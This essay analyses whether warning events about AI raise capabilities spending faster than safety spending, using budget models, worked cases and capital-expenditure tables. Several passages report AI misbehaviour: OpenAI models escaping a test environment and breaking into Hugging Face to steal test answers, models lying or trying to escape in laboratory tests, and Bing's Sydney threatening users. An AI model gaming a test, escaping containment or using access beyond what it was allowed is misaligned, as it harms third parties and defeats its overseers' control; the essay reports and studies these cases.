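# Do Warnings About AI Raise Capabilities Spending More Than Safety Spending?

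## The hope placed in warning events, and the objection to it

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent severe harm from artificial intelligence. People in the field work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. They also test new models for dangerous abilities and design ways to contain systems that misbehave. The developers of the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, pay for part of this work, and charities and governments pay for much of the rest. Safety spending is the money that goes into this work and into public oversight. It is much smaller than capabilities spending, which is the money that goes into making AI systems more capable through research, training, and the computing capacity for both. The safety ratio is safety spending divided by capabilities spending over the same period.

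A warning event is one that many people take as evidence that AI is, or soon will be, powerful or dangerous. Many people who worry about AI expect such an event to raise safety spending relative to capabilities spending, because they think donors will give, talented people will change careers and politicians will act. The objection is that an event that shows the public how dangerous AI is also shows investors and governments how powerful it is, and they may respond by spending more to develop it. Safety spending could then rise but still shrink relative to capabilities spending.

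### Fire alarms and warning shots

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that works on AI risk, argued that a fire alarm lets people leave without looking foolish, because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it. He did not think its purpose was to give evidence of a fire, since smoke coming from under a door is better evidence than a bell, and people ignore the smoke. He relied on a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who feigned indifference responded 10% of the time. In five of eight groups of three ordinary students, nobody reacted, even when the smoke made them cough, because each was watching the others for a sign of worry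 while trying to look calm.

For AI, a fire alarm would be a signal that makes it common knowledge that advanced AI is near, so that acting on it becomes socially acceptable. Yudkowsky predicted that no such signal would come before artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever a human mind can, was running. Even the people closest to a technology misjudge it. In 1901, Wilbur Wright said powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he helped build the first aeroplane. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw one. Every sign of AGI would therefore remain open to dispute. Yudkowsky did grant that if agreement somehow arrived, alignment would probably stop being neglected, though sadly late, and most of the hope placed in warning events is for that outcome.

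A warning shot is a warning event in which AI does, or nearly does, visible but limited harm. Some writers include the good effect in the definition. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, defined it as an event that makes a substantial share of governments, researchers and other relevant people more worried about existential risk from AI and more supportive of "AI research". He presumably meant safety research, but his wording also covers capabilities research, which the objection says warnings will encourage. His post required the event to change the minds of more than half of the relevant sceptics. One respondent thought this threshold too high, since COVID-19 would probably fail the same test for pandemics. The respondent still expected lesser failures, such as AI employees embezzling funds and AI soldiers deserting,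 to leave the AI community "radically different".

*Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* describes the ordinary form of this hope. Its writer had long assumed that a warning shot would come and that politicians would wake up, legislate and invest in time, but now doubts that a public split into separate information worlds can still hear such a warning. The computer scientist Stuart Russell recounts a bleaker form in NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*. He says the head of one AI company privately called a Chernobyl-scale disaster the best case, because it would get governments to regulate.

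In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Many people thought this was the warning event they had hoped for. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, recalled that some security experts had been waiting for a "Three Mile Island for AI", a reference to the 1979 American reactor accident. Peter Wallich, formerly of the British government's AI Security Institute, told Kahn and Forlini that the incident was a clear warning shot.

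Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, disagreed with this reading of the facts and objected to the word "rogue". In Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, Khlaaf attributes the episode to a faulty reward function and says OpenAI had directed the models to do the task and given them the access to carry it out. Two years earlier, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2024) had argued in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* that such disagreements would keep happening because a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Gwern's example was Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened its users in 2023. Some people saw a machine attempting manipulation, others an easily patched bug, and before long most people saw a joke. If nothing very bad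 happens, an observer can always infer that the danger was exaggerated. On this account, people who promise to take the risk seriously after a warning shot are promising little more than to be convinced when something convinces them.

Gwern's point also limits what a definition should contain. If a warning shot is defined as an event that wins support for safety, nobody can test whether warning shots win that support. The definition of a warning event therefore requires only that many people draw some conclusion about AI's power or danger, and it leaves open where the money then goes.

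### Bensinger's objection

Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at MIRI, took up that question in an online comment in 2022. He had noticed that many people in effective altruism, a movement that supplies much of the charitable money for AI safety, were basing their plans on a warning shot that would make everyone get serious. Bensinger thought a warning shot was more likely to make matters worse, and he gave a long list of reasons. The strictest rules would probably come in the places that already cared most about safety, so they would slow careful developers more than reckless ones. A shock makes people more afraid without helping them understand the problem better, and frightened people make hasty decisions that are hard to undo. Machine-learning researchers might turn against the whole subject of safety. A government might take AI over and run it worse. He also noted, in a single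 line in the middle of the list, that the event could convince everyone that AI is "super powerful and important" and deserves far more investment.

Bensinger also estimated the effect of a warning shot in 2023, in a scenario where AGI would otherwise arrive in 2050 with a 1% chance of things going well. He gave an 85% chance that the warning shot would have no major effect, a 12% chance that it would make the situation a lot worse and a 3% chance that it would make it a lot better, which makes a major effect four times as likely to be bad as good.

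Bensinger himself called these numbers unreliable and unstable, and they concern a much larger event than anything AI has yet caused. He used "warning shot" to mean an occasion when people widely believe that AI has done a very large amount of destruction, about as suddenly as the attacks of 11 September 2001 and at least a tenth as shocking, tragic and deadly, which means hundreds of deaths. He put the chance of any such event ever happening at about one in eight. The 12% also covers every reason on the list, and Bensinger never estimated how much of it came from investment, so the odds are not evidence for the investment effect in particular.

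### The argument in five premises

A line in a list is a suggestion, and it takes some work to turn it into an argument. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. The event is recognised: people who control budgets, among others, take it as a sign that AI is powerful or dangerous.
2. It carries news of AI's power as well as news of its danger.
3. Those with the most money respond to the news of power.
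4. Capabilities budgets therefore grow by at least as large a proportion as safety budgets.
5. A lower safety ratio leaves the world less prepared for severe harm from AI.

Getting people to recognise a warning is harder than optimists suppose. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *Will there be warning shots?*, a 2025 online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describe the response to AI systems that lied or tried to escape in laboratory tests as "a collective shrug", and add that even COVID-19 brought no ban on the riskiest virus research. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study of sceptics who would raise their estimate of the risk only from 0.10% to 0.25% after a series of warning shots that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. An event that nobody notices changes neither safety nor capabilities spending,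 which undercuts the hope and the objection equally. The worst case for safety is that people notice how capable an AI is but miss the danger, as someone might who laughs at a chatbot's threats but is impressed by its fluency.

The premise about news of power is the best supported of the five, at least when AI does harm by being good at something. A system that breaks into a company unaided is plainly capable. Kahn and Forlini call such a disclosure "both an alarming admission and a subtle brag", and they note that many people suspect AI companies of issuing warnings as marketing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rejects that suspicion in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, arguing that companies discourage their own employees from talking about existential risk. The argument doesn't depend on who is right, because an investor can draw the commercial lesson even from a sincere warning.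 According to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington within days of the disclosure, pressing for the speedy release of the company's latest model, which had just hacked into Hugging Face.

It is much less certain whether the largest budgets follow news of AI's power. Investors in AI own a share of what more capable systems earn, but general safety brings them no comparable return. Fear can also lead people to build more capable AI. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist using AI to make a bioweapon, after which the AI companies insist on rushing ahead to a better pandemic-defence AI. A milder reaction of this kind followed the Hugging Face hack. Hugging Face had defended itself with a Chinese model because American ones kept refusing its requests, and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University concluded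 that American policy should support open models able to compete with China's. Robert Trager of Oxford University thought governments might have to build frontier AI for defence themselves. Both responses to the danger involve more capable AI. But danger can also frighten customers away. The security researcher Jake Williams, who suspected a failure of OpenAI's own controls, asked why any business would trust the company with sensitive data again. If enough customers shared his doubts, the event would cut the revenue that pays for capabilities.

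The objection depends mostly on its claim about proportions, that warning events raise capabilities spending more than safety spending. A rise in budgets after an event doesn't establish this. The rise has to be compared with what each side would have spent without the event, and capabilities spending was already climbing steeply. Safety spending also starts so low that a few large donors could double it.

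The worry about preparedness is partly about time. In a more hopeful scenario than the one behind his odds, Bensinger gave humanity a 10% chance of surviving AGI in 2050 and guessed that ten more years would double it. Investment that brings AGI forward leaves less time to prepare, and extra safety money may or may not make up for the loss. How well the ratio of capabilities spending to safety spending measures the effect on preparedness depends on what the safety money buys and whether it must keep pace with capabilities.

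The premises contain a small gap. "At least as large a proportion" allows the two budgets to grow at the same rate, in which case the safety ratio stays the same and the premise about a lower ratio does not apply. The objection could therefore be making any of three claims. The weakest is that the ratio does not improve, which is enough to defeat the hope that an event will correct the imbalance, even if safety spending grows a great deal. A stronger claim is that the ratio falls, which requires capabilities spending to grow by a larger proportion than safety spending. The strongest is that the event does net harm, leaving the world worse off than if it had never happened. Bensinger's odds are about net harm. Budget figures alone cannot establish net harm, because safety research might succeed despite a falling ratio, and a bad law could do damage without changing the ratio.

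### Four kinds of event

The premises will hold better for some causes of alarm than for others. A commercial demonstration, such as OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, shows what AI can do by letting customers use it. Investors can see this for themselves, but observers have to infer the danger. A rival's demonstration, such as the model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, adds the fear of falling behind, which governments feel as well as companies.

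Disclosing a dangerous capability shows that a model is both powerful and dangerous. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that on 7 April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because it could find and exploit unknown security flaws. A bank will see that capability as a threat, but a military planner may see it as an opportunity. Most people who hope for a warning shot have in mind accidents and loss of control, where an AI system acts outside its developer's limits and the developer fails to stop it in time. Whether these events also show that AI is powerful depends on how the harm happened. The Hugging Face hack showed power because it took skill. A self-driving car that fails to see a pedestrian shows that AI can be both dangerous and weak, so it should attract less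 new capabilities spending, if any.

One of the most effective alarms of 2026 was Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic over safety in September, which became news far beyond the industry. Mowshowitz quotes the pollster David Shor, who found that the importance voters attach to AI rose as much in one week as in the whole previous year, though it still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues. Researchers who spoke to Huo (2026) for *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* still feared that the companies were racing ahead while safety lagged. A resignation demonstrates no new capability, so the five premises imply that it should be better for the safety ratio than a hack. But in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) argues that people had warned about AI risk for years without lasting effect, and that Coxon's warning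 spread because two pieces of news about AI's power had already made the public receptive: the Hugging Face hack and OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem in the mathematics of fluids.

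## The ratio of safety spending to capabilities spending

Whether a lower ratio of safety spending to capabilities spending leaves the world less prepared depends on how money turns into progress in each area. Modest changes in the assumptions about this reverse the answer.

The safety ratio is r = S/C, where S is safety spending in a given year and C is capabilities spending in the same year. If a warning event multiplies S by a and C by b, compared with what they would have been without it, the ratio becomes r × a/b, which is lower than r if and only if b is larger than a. The ratio can therefore rise even when the event adds more dollars to capabilities than to safety. For example, if C is $100bn and S is $0.2bn, an event that adds $20bn to capabilities and $0.1bn to safety raises the ratio from 1:500 to 1:400, because capabilities spending grows by a fifth and safety spending by half.

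### Two worked cases

Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that advanced AI arrives once developers have spent a further $1,000bn on capabilities. At $100bn a year, it arrives in ten years, and safety spending of $0.2bn a year pays for $2bn of safety work by then. Now suppose an alarm raises capabilities spending fivefold, to $500bn a year, and safety spending fourfold, to $0.8bn a year. Advanced AI then arrives in two years, after only $1.6bn of safety work. The ratio of safety spending to capabilities spending falls by a fifth, from 1:500 to 1:625, and so does the total amount of safety work done before advanced AI arrives.

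In this model, if the ratio of safety spending to capabilities spending (r) falls, so does the total safety work done before advanced AI arrives. The time to arrival is $1,000bn divided by annual capabilities spending (C). Multiplying that time by annual safety spending (S) gives S/C × $1,000bn, which is r × $1,000bn. At a ratio of 1:500, researchers do $2bn of safety work before advanced AI arrives, whether it takes ten years or one. If the model is right, the ratio is the right thing to watch, because less safety work gets done before arrival when capabilities spending grows faster than safety spending, even if both rise.

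A dollar probably buys less progress when developers spend faster, though the model assumes it always buys the same amount. A company that spends five times as much in a year will hire less suitable people, duplicate experiments and start some projects before it has the results that should guide them. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) models how an AI company should divide its computing capacity among customers, capability research and safety research, and assumes that yearly progress grows with the square root of C. If we scale that rule so that advanced AI still takes ten years to arrive without the alarm, multiplying C by 5 makes progress only √5, or about 2.24, times as fast, and advanced AI arrives in about 4.5 years. At $0.8bn a year, that leaves time for about $3.6bn of safety work, nearly twice as much as before the alarm, even though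 the ratio falls as far as in the linear case.

| | Before the alarm | After it, if progress grows in line with C | After it, if progress grows with √C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities spending per year | $100bn | $500bn | $500bn |
| Safety spending per year | $0.2bn | $0.8bn | $0.8bn |
| Safety ratio | 1:500 | 1:625 | 1:625 |
| Years until advanced AI | 10 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Safety spending before arrival | $2bn | $1.6bn | $3.6bn |

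Safety work before arrival increases exactly when safety spending grows by a larger factor than the pace of capability progress. If safety spending grows by a factor a, capabilities spending C grows by a factor b, and the pace is proportional to C^ε, then safety work changes by a factor of a/b^ε. When capabilities spending grows fivefold, safety spending has to grow fivefold to keep safety work from falling if ε is 1, about 2.2-fold if ε is 0.5, and about 1.6-fold if ε is 0.3. When a is between b^ε and b, the ratio of safety to capabilities spending falls but safety work before arrival still rises. If ε were above 1, so that each extra dollar made the others more productive, safety work could shrink while the ratio rose. The condition still holds when AI systems speed up their own development, provided that the speedup at each level of capability is the same before and after the event.

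Much therefore depends on ε. Gan assumed a value of 0.5 for the main calculations, without estimating it, and also tried values from 0.3 to 1. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has said that AI research has "diminishing returns to simultaneous human effort", which would put ε below 1. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), an essay by the AI safety company Conjecture, quotes this remark but disputes much else in Christiano's argument.

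Existing growth in computing capacity further weakens the effect on timing. In Gan's model, the company's computing capacity doubles every six months, and a dangerous period of AI development lasts 18 months at full speed. Halving the share of capacity that goes to capability research lengthens the period to 22.1 months, compared with 25.5 months without the growth. The slowed company has more computers by the time it reaches the later stages, which makes up for part of the delay. By the same formula, a fivefold increase in research computing would shorten the 18 months to about 10, compared with 8 under the plain square-root rule. When capabilities spending is already climbing steeply, a sudden addition brings advanced AI forward by less than the worked cases imply, so safety researchers have more time than those cases suggest.

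### What a dollar of safety money buys

The encouraging result in the square-root case assumes that extra money buys less and less capability while every extra dollar of safety money counts in full. If yearly safety progress also grows with the square root of the money, then safety progress before arrival changes by √a/√b, a fall of about 11% in the example. The ratio then again reliably shows whether safety progress before arrival rises or falls. The square-root case therefore supports hope in warning events only if safety research absorbs a sudden increase in money better than capability research does. There is some reason to think it does, since a field that receives one five-hundredth of the money should still have good projects waiting for funds. But a small field also has few experienced people to supervise new researchers.

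More money cannot speed up some research much. Thousands of people can search a model for faults at the same time, but developing a theory of how such models form goals may take several steps, each of which depends on the one before. If that work needed six years, it would finish in time if advanced AI were ten years away, but not if advanced AI were four and a half years away, whatever its budget. Conjecture calls the arrival of the first lethal AI a hard deadline for solving alignment, and argues that even a slight acceleration early in a period of exponential progress can bring that date forward considerably.

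In Gan's model, half of safety learning accrues with calendar time and needs no dedicated computing capacity. It comes, for instance, from studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Doubling the safety share therefore speeds up learning by about a fifth, and quadrupling it speeds up learning by half. Gan applies this curve to shares of computing capacity, so applying it to money goes beyond the model. In the square-root case above, learning would run 1.5 times as fast for 4.5 years, which adds up to 6.7 years of learning at the old rate instead of ten. Researchers would learn a third less despite spending nearly twice as much money. To learn as much as before, they would have to increase safety spending about twelvefold. If both budgets grew fivefold, leaving the ratio unchanged, more than a quarter of the learning would still be lost.

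So the ratio can mislead in both directions. If haste hurts capability research more than safety research, a falling ratio exaggerates how far safety is falling behind. But safety can also fall behind while the ratio holds steady, if safety research needs time more than money.

Slower development is not always safer, either. Gan divides the danger into state risk, which accumulates for every month that people operate a model of a given capability, and step risk, which comes with each increase in capability. Slower development adds months of state risk, but researchers know more by the time each stronger model appears. At the productivity Gan assumes for safety research, that knowledge reduces the danger by more than the extra months increase it. If safety research were less than about 16% as productive as that, cutting capability research without changing anything else would increase the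 total danger. The argument from lost time therefore depends on safety researchers using the time well, and not everyone who worries about AI believes they would.

The worked cases also give a dollar the same value in every year. Anthropic maintains that effective safety research requires close contact with frontier systems. As a company that builds those systems, it has an interest in this view, but that does not make the view unreasonable. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) argues that time late in AI development is worth much more than time early on, because haste is riskier then and more capable AI can help with alignment. If this is right, the ratio matters little in the years when models are still weak. An event that doubled capabilities spending for a few years and then prompted governments to slow the last stage could do good on balance, even though the ratio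 would have looked very bad at first.

Gan's results support spending on safety early, because knowledge gained early reduces every later risk. In the model, a constant safety share cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%. A plan that reduces service to customers by the same amount, but starts with more than a third of computing capacity in safety and lowers that share as capability grows, cuts it to 51.0%. The 75% is an illustrative figure taken from the AI Futures Project, so only the comparison between plans is meaningful. Later spending would be better only if safety research became more than three times as productive over the period. But Gan's period starts when AI already automates machine learning engineering, so even early spending in the model happens late by ordinary standards, which removes much of the disagreement with the AI Futures Project.

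AI may well make safety research much more productive. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code and the world needs a plan to hit the brakes*, Anthropic gave an open-ended safety problem in April 2026 to nine copies of its model Claude, which proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings. In 800 hours of combined work, at a computing cost of about $18,000, they closed 97% of the performance gap that the task measured. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in a week. Capabilities spending pays for models that are better at research, so a safety dollar could buy far more after a burst of that spending than before it. However, the agents could check their work on this problem against a score, and many alignment questions have no such score. The same agents can also do capabilities research, so they help safety only if they speed up safety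 research more than they speed up the development of the next model, or if developers assign more of them to safety research.

Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* that, in a sample week in July 2026, safety work received about 6% of the computing capacity Anthropic used for AI research, but 12% of the capacity used for research that AI carried out itself. This is thin evidence because it covers one week at one company, and Anthropic is unlikely to be typical.

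### Risk as the yardstick

Some economists would judge safety spending by how much danger the next dollar removes and whether people would pay a dollar to remove it, rather than by comparing it with capabilities spending. The newsletter Platypus Economics explains the method with airbags, which cost Americans about $6bn a year and prevent about 5,000 deaths, or $1.2m for each life. American regulators value a life saved at about $10m, so airbags are well worth their cost, regardless of what carmakers spend on engines. The newsletter applies a framework by the economist Chad Jones, who is on leave from Stanford University to work at Anthropic, and concludes that society should spend a lot more on AI safety than it does now.

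*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by looking at total consumption. Even if p(doom), the probability that AI destroys humanity, is as low as the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimates, a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the danger. The calculation assumes that the money guarantees a good outcome, which no safety budget can do, so it gives an upper limit on what safety is worth and doesn't show what the next billion dollars would achieve.

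On this view, an alarm that raises safety spending from $0.2bn to $0.8bn a year has improved a budget that is still much too small, and the lower ratio is not in itself an objection. The view also allows for the benefits of capabilities, such as new medicines, which the ratio leaves out. But capabilities spending may bring forward a date after which safety research is of little use, whereas a carmaker's spending on engines doesn't do this to airbags. An economist who values the next safety dollar therefore still has to estimate how much more dangerous, and how much nearer, the extra capabilities spending has made advanced AI. The pace of progress matters more to that estimate than the ratio does.

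### Counting the two sides

Nobody publishes S or C, although both have been treated as known so far. The available substitutes can differ by large factors.

Most of the AI spending reported in headlines is capital expenditure, chiefly on data centres and chips, and much of that capacity serves customers. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing capacity. Even within those companies, the split between research and serving customers changes over time. Gan collects estimates that research and development made up about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. If both are right, this shift alone would raise the safety ratio by half, with total compute spending and safety spending unchanged. Counting all data centres as capabilities spending would hide that change. For Anthropic,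 Gan can calculate only that at least 73% of compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, a category that includes free users and safety research as well as new models.

Excluding all spending on serving customers would also be a mistake. Anthropic describes its computing capacity as "a single, fungible pool", so chips used to serve customers this year can be used to train a model next year. Customers' payments also help finance research. Capital expenditure overstates developers' current spending on capabilities, but it indicates how much they could soon spend.

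The choice of denominator for safety spending also matters. In a second model, with three competing developers, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares two scenarios in which safety gets 25% of all computing capacity. When the developers race, they put the other 75% into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 53.6%. When a common rule limits capability research to a tiny share and most of the capacity serves customers, the probability is 4.1%. Safety's share of total spending is the same in both scenarios, but the ratio of safety to capabilities spending is far higher in the second, so reporting safety as a percentage of a company's whole budget would hide the difference.

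Research that makes models both safer and more capable is harder to classify. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture, and doubts that a regulator could separate the two, because the company knows so much more about its own work. A disputed example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Christiano thought that it mattered little for progress in capabilities and that others would have developed it anyway. Conjecture replies that few researchers were under commercial pressure to find such techniques before ChatGPT, and that small early steps can have large effects.

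Arithmetic supports Christiano in the ordinary case. At a ratio of 1:500, even if every safety dollar advanced capabilities as much as a capabilities dollar does, total capability effort would rise by only 0.2%. Conjecture's worry applies to the rare discovery whose effect is far out of proportion to its cost, which can't be predicted from budgets. The overlap between safety and capabilities research would matter more if safety budgets were larger. Gan imagines a regulator who must fix the shares of computing capacity before learning how safety research works. Not knowing how productive the research is raises the probability of catastrophe by at most about 0.15 percentage points, but not knowing whether it also advances capabilities can raise it by 5.9 points.

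The measured ratio depends heavily on how research is labelled. If a company's research were 6% plainly safety work, 84% plainly capability work and 10% work that serves both, the ratio would be about 1:16 with the mixed work counted as capabilities. Counting it as safety would make the ratio about 1:5, almost three times as high for the same work. For its 6% figure, Anthropic followed the stricter practice of counting work that advanced both equally as capability work, but Gan points out that the figure rests on best-effort labels.

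A consistent error in reported spending doesn't affect the assessment of a warning event. If a company always reports twice its true safety spending, the growth factor a stays the same, and so does the comparison with b. The comparison becomes unreliable when the event changes what companies label as safety. After a public scare, a company has good reason to describe its reliability or cybersecurity work as safety, so its reported safety spending could jump without any new research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) proposes the allocation of computing capacity as one of three measures for the public to follow, and the company plans to have outside evaluators monitor such figures. That would help only if the evaluators also keep the definitions constant.

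Safety's share of AI research can differ depending on whether it is measured by money, staff, publications or computing time. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites an estimate that 1–3% of AI publications concern safety, which is not comparable with Anthropic's 6% because that figure is a share of research computing. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses a language model to sort companies' research outputs by title into safety, capabilities and other topics, and tracks safety's share over time. It warns against reading much into the difference between Google DeepMind and its rivals, because an entry in an index of papers is not equivalent to a post on the front page of a company's website. A short note and the training of an enormous model may also count as one output each.

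Safety research has tended to need people more than chips, so safety's share of staff will usually be higher than its share of spending. AI agents may change this. The nine agents in Anthropic's experiment cost less than many researchers earn in two months. If agents like them replace salaried staff, measured safety spending could fall even as the amount of safety research rises.

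## Commercial demonstrations: what followed ChatGPT

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot open to the public. The release is the most direct test of whether the largest budgets follow news of AI's power. It did no obvious harm that might have scared off customers or investors. Capabilities spending rose enormously over the next four years, but most of the rise began a year or more after the release, and ChatGPT probably caused only part of it.

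### The scramble of 2023

Google reacted within weeks. SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI's chatbot* (2022) summarises a New York Times story from that December, which reported that Google regarded ChatGPT as a "code red" threat to its search engine. About two months after ChatGPT appeared, Google unveiled its chatbot, Bard. The Decoder, citing Bloomberg's sources, reported that managers also wanted generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, in every major Google service with more than a billion users within months. They planned more than 20 AI products for the year.

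In January 2023 Microsoft, already an investor in OpenAI, announced a much larger stake, which Tech Newsday's *Google issues Code Red over Microsoft investment in OpenAI* (2023) puts at $10bn. Amazon invested $4bn in Anthropic that September and Google another $2bn in October, according to Where's Your Ed At's *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services*. Two new laboratories, xAI and Mistral AI, also started that year. In 2025 Mira Murati and other former OpenAI researchers raised $2bn for Thinking Machines Lab in its first funding round.

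Total private investment in AI companies fell in 2023 despite these deals. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), counts $113.0bn worldwide in 2022 and $104.3bn in 2023. Investment rose to $151.5bn in 2024, only a little more than the $145.4bn of 2021, before ChatGPT was released. It then more than doubled to $344.7bn in 2025, of which generative AI companies received $170.9bn.

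These totals only roughly measure capabilities spending. They include drone makers and medical software, and they leave out what large companies spend from their own revenue. The survey's biggest category, at $143.2bn in 2025, combines AI infrastructure, models, research and governance, so it could include both a company selling safety tests and one training frontier models.

### Capital expenditure, 2022 to 2026

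Charles Fitzgerald has reviewed the largest cloud companies' capital expenditure every year for a decade on his website, Platformonomics. The yearly figures below come from his reviews, *Follow the CAPEX* (2023) through *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. The last column shows the companies' own forecasts as of October 2026.

| Capital expenditure, $bn | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
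|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 67.5 | 53.7 | 83.9 | 134.7 | 220 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 31.5 | 32.3 | 52.5 | 91.5 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 28.4 | 41.2 | 75.6 | 118.0 | 170 |
| Meta | 32.0 | 28.1 | 39.2 | 72.2 | 135–145 |
| Total | 159.4 | 155.3 | 251.2 | 416.4 | 720–740 |
| Change on the year | | −3% | +62% | +66% | +73% to +78% |

Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that the four companies spent more than $210bn in the third quarter of 2026 alone, 84% more than a year earlier. He thinks they will probably spend a combined trillion dollars in 2027 unless there is serious pacing, a deliberate slowing of frontier AI development.

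The figures cover each company's total capital expenditure, not just AI. Amazon's include warehouses and delivery vans, and its cloud division, AWS, accounted for only 64% of the company's total in 2024. Epoch AI points out that companies define capital expenditure differently and that none of them publishes the share that goes to AI. Published totals also differ. The Stanford survey gives Google more than $150bn for 2025, compared with $91.5bn in the table.

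In 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, the four companies in the table together spent slightly less than in 2022. Google's spending rose by 2%, less than inflation, and Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2024) concludes that there was "no infrastructure 'Code Red'" that year. Amazon cut its total spending by a fifth, and AWS reduced its investment for the first time. Only Microsoft, which had to supply the computers that ran ChatGPT, spent much more.

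Total spending stayed flat, but what the companies bought changed. Epoch AI reports that the chipmaker Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023. Amazon was cutting back on warehouses after overbuilding in the pandemic, and Meta was shifting its planned spending towards AI while reducing the total. Some of the early response to ChatGPT was therefore money moved from other uses, which company-wide totals can't show.

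### What the developers spent on research

Developers' research and training costs are a narrower measure of capabilities spending than spending on data centres, and figures for them are harder to find. According to the Stanford survey, which uses data from Epoch AI, OpenAI spent about $0.42bn on computing in 2022 and $16.3bn in 2025. If about half of the 2025 figure went to research and development, in line with the estimates that Gan collected, OpenAI spent about $8bn on computing for that work, nearly twenty times its total computing spending in 2022.

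Anthropic's spending on computing has grown faster. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the company spent $433m in all of 2023 and nearly $10bn in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates from the company's stock-market filing that training, research and internal use took at least $5.93bn in the first half of 2026, compared with at least $1.20bn a year earlier. Not all of this spending went towards capabilities.

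Only a small part of research spending pays for the models that companies release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5bn on research computing in 2024, roughly a tenth of it on final training runs. The rest went on experiments, model-generated training data, and models it never released.

After a demonstration, a rival can skip some of that exploration. Denain and Wu note that a company may learn from published work, train on a leading model's answers, or simply discover that something is possible and concentrate on it. A successful product can thus make a competitor's next dollar more productive, an effect on capabilities that doesn't show up in budgets. Denain and Wu's evidence for this is thin. Companies that follow others should spend a larger share on final training runs, and the Chinese developer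 MiniMax did spend 23%, compared with OpenAI's 10%. But Z.ai, another Chinese developer, spent only 12%.

### How much of the rise ChatGPT caused

Extending the earlier trend is the simplest way to estimate what the four companies would have spent in 2025 if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Fitzgerald's figures imply that their combined capital expenditure grew by about 11% in 2022. At that rate, it would have reached about $220bn in 2025. The companies actually spent 1.9 times as much, a difference of nearly $200bn that the earlier trend does not explain.

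ChatGPT probably doesn't account for all of that, because the same period included three years of better models, growing sales and competition from China. 2022 is also an unusual baseline, since Amazon was winding down the largest building programme in its history while Meta was raising its spending by two thirds.

The extra growth looks smaller for developers' research costs. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a frontier model grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2024. At that rate, OpenAI's $0.42bn would have grown to $5.8bn by 2025. OpenAI actually spent roughly $8bn on research and development, 1.4 times as much. However, this excess is very sensitive to the assumed trend, and it disappears if the underlying growth was 2.7-fold a year. Epoch AI's estimate may also include some of ChatGPT's effect on costs, because it covers models trained after ChatGPT's release.

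If those two comparisons are roughly right, events since 2022 multiplied capabilities spending by a factor b of between 1.4 and 1.9. Safety spending would have had to grow by the same factor to keep the safety ratio level. Neither number is reliable, but both are far below the twentyfold growth that a before-and-after comparison suggests.

Developers were already scaling up their models before ChatGPT drew public attention. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 months before it released ChatGPT. GPT-4, which was much stronger than the model behind the first ChatGPT, came out in March 2023. Without ChatGPT, investors would probably have had a similar surprise a little later. In that case, ChatGPT mainly made the boom start earlier, which still matters if it gave safety researchers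 less time.

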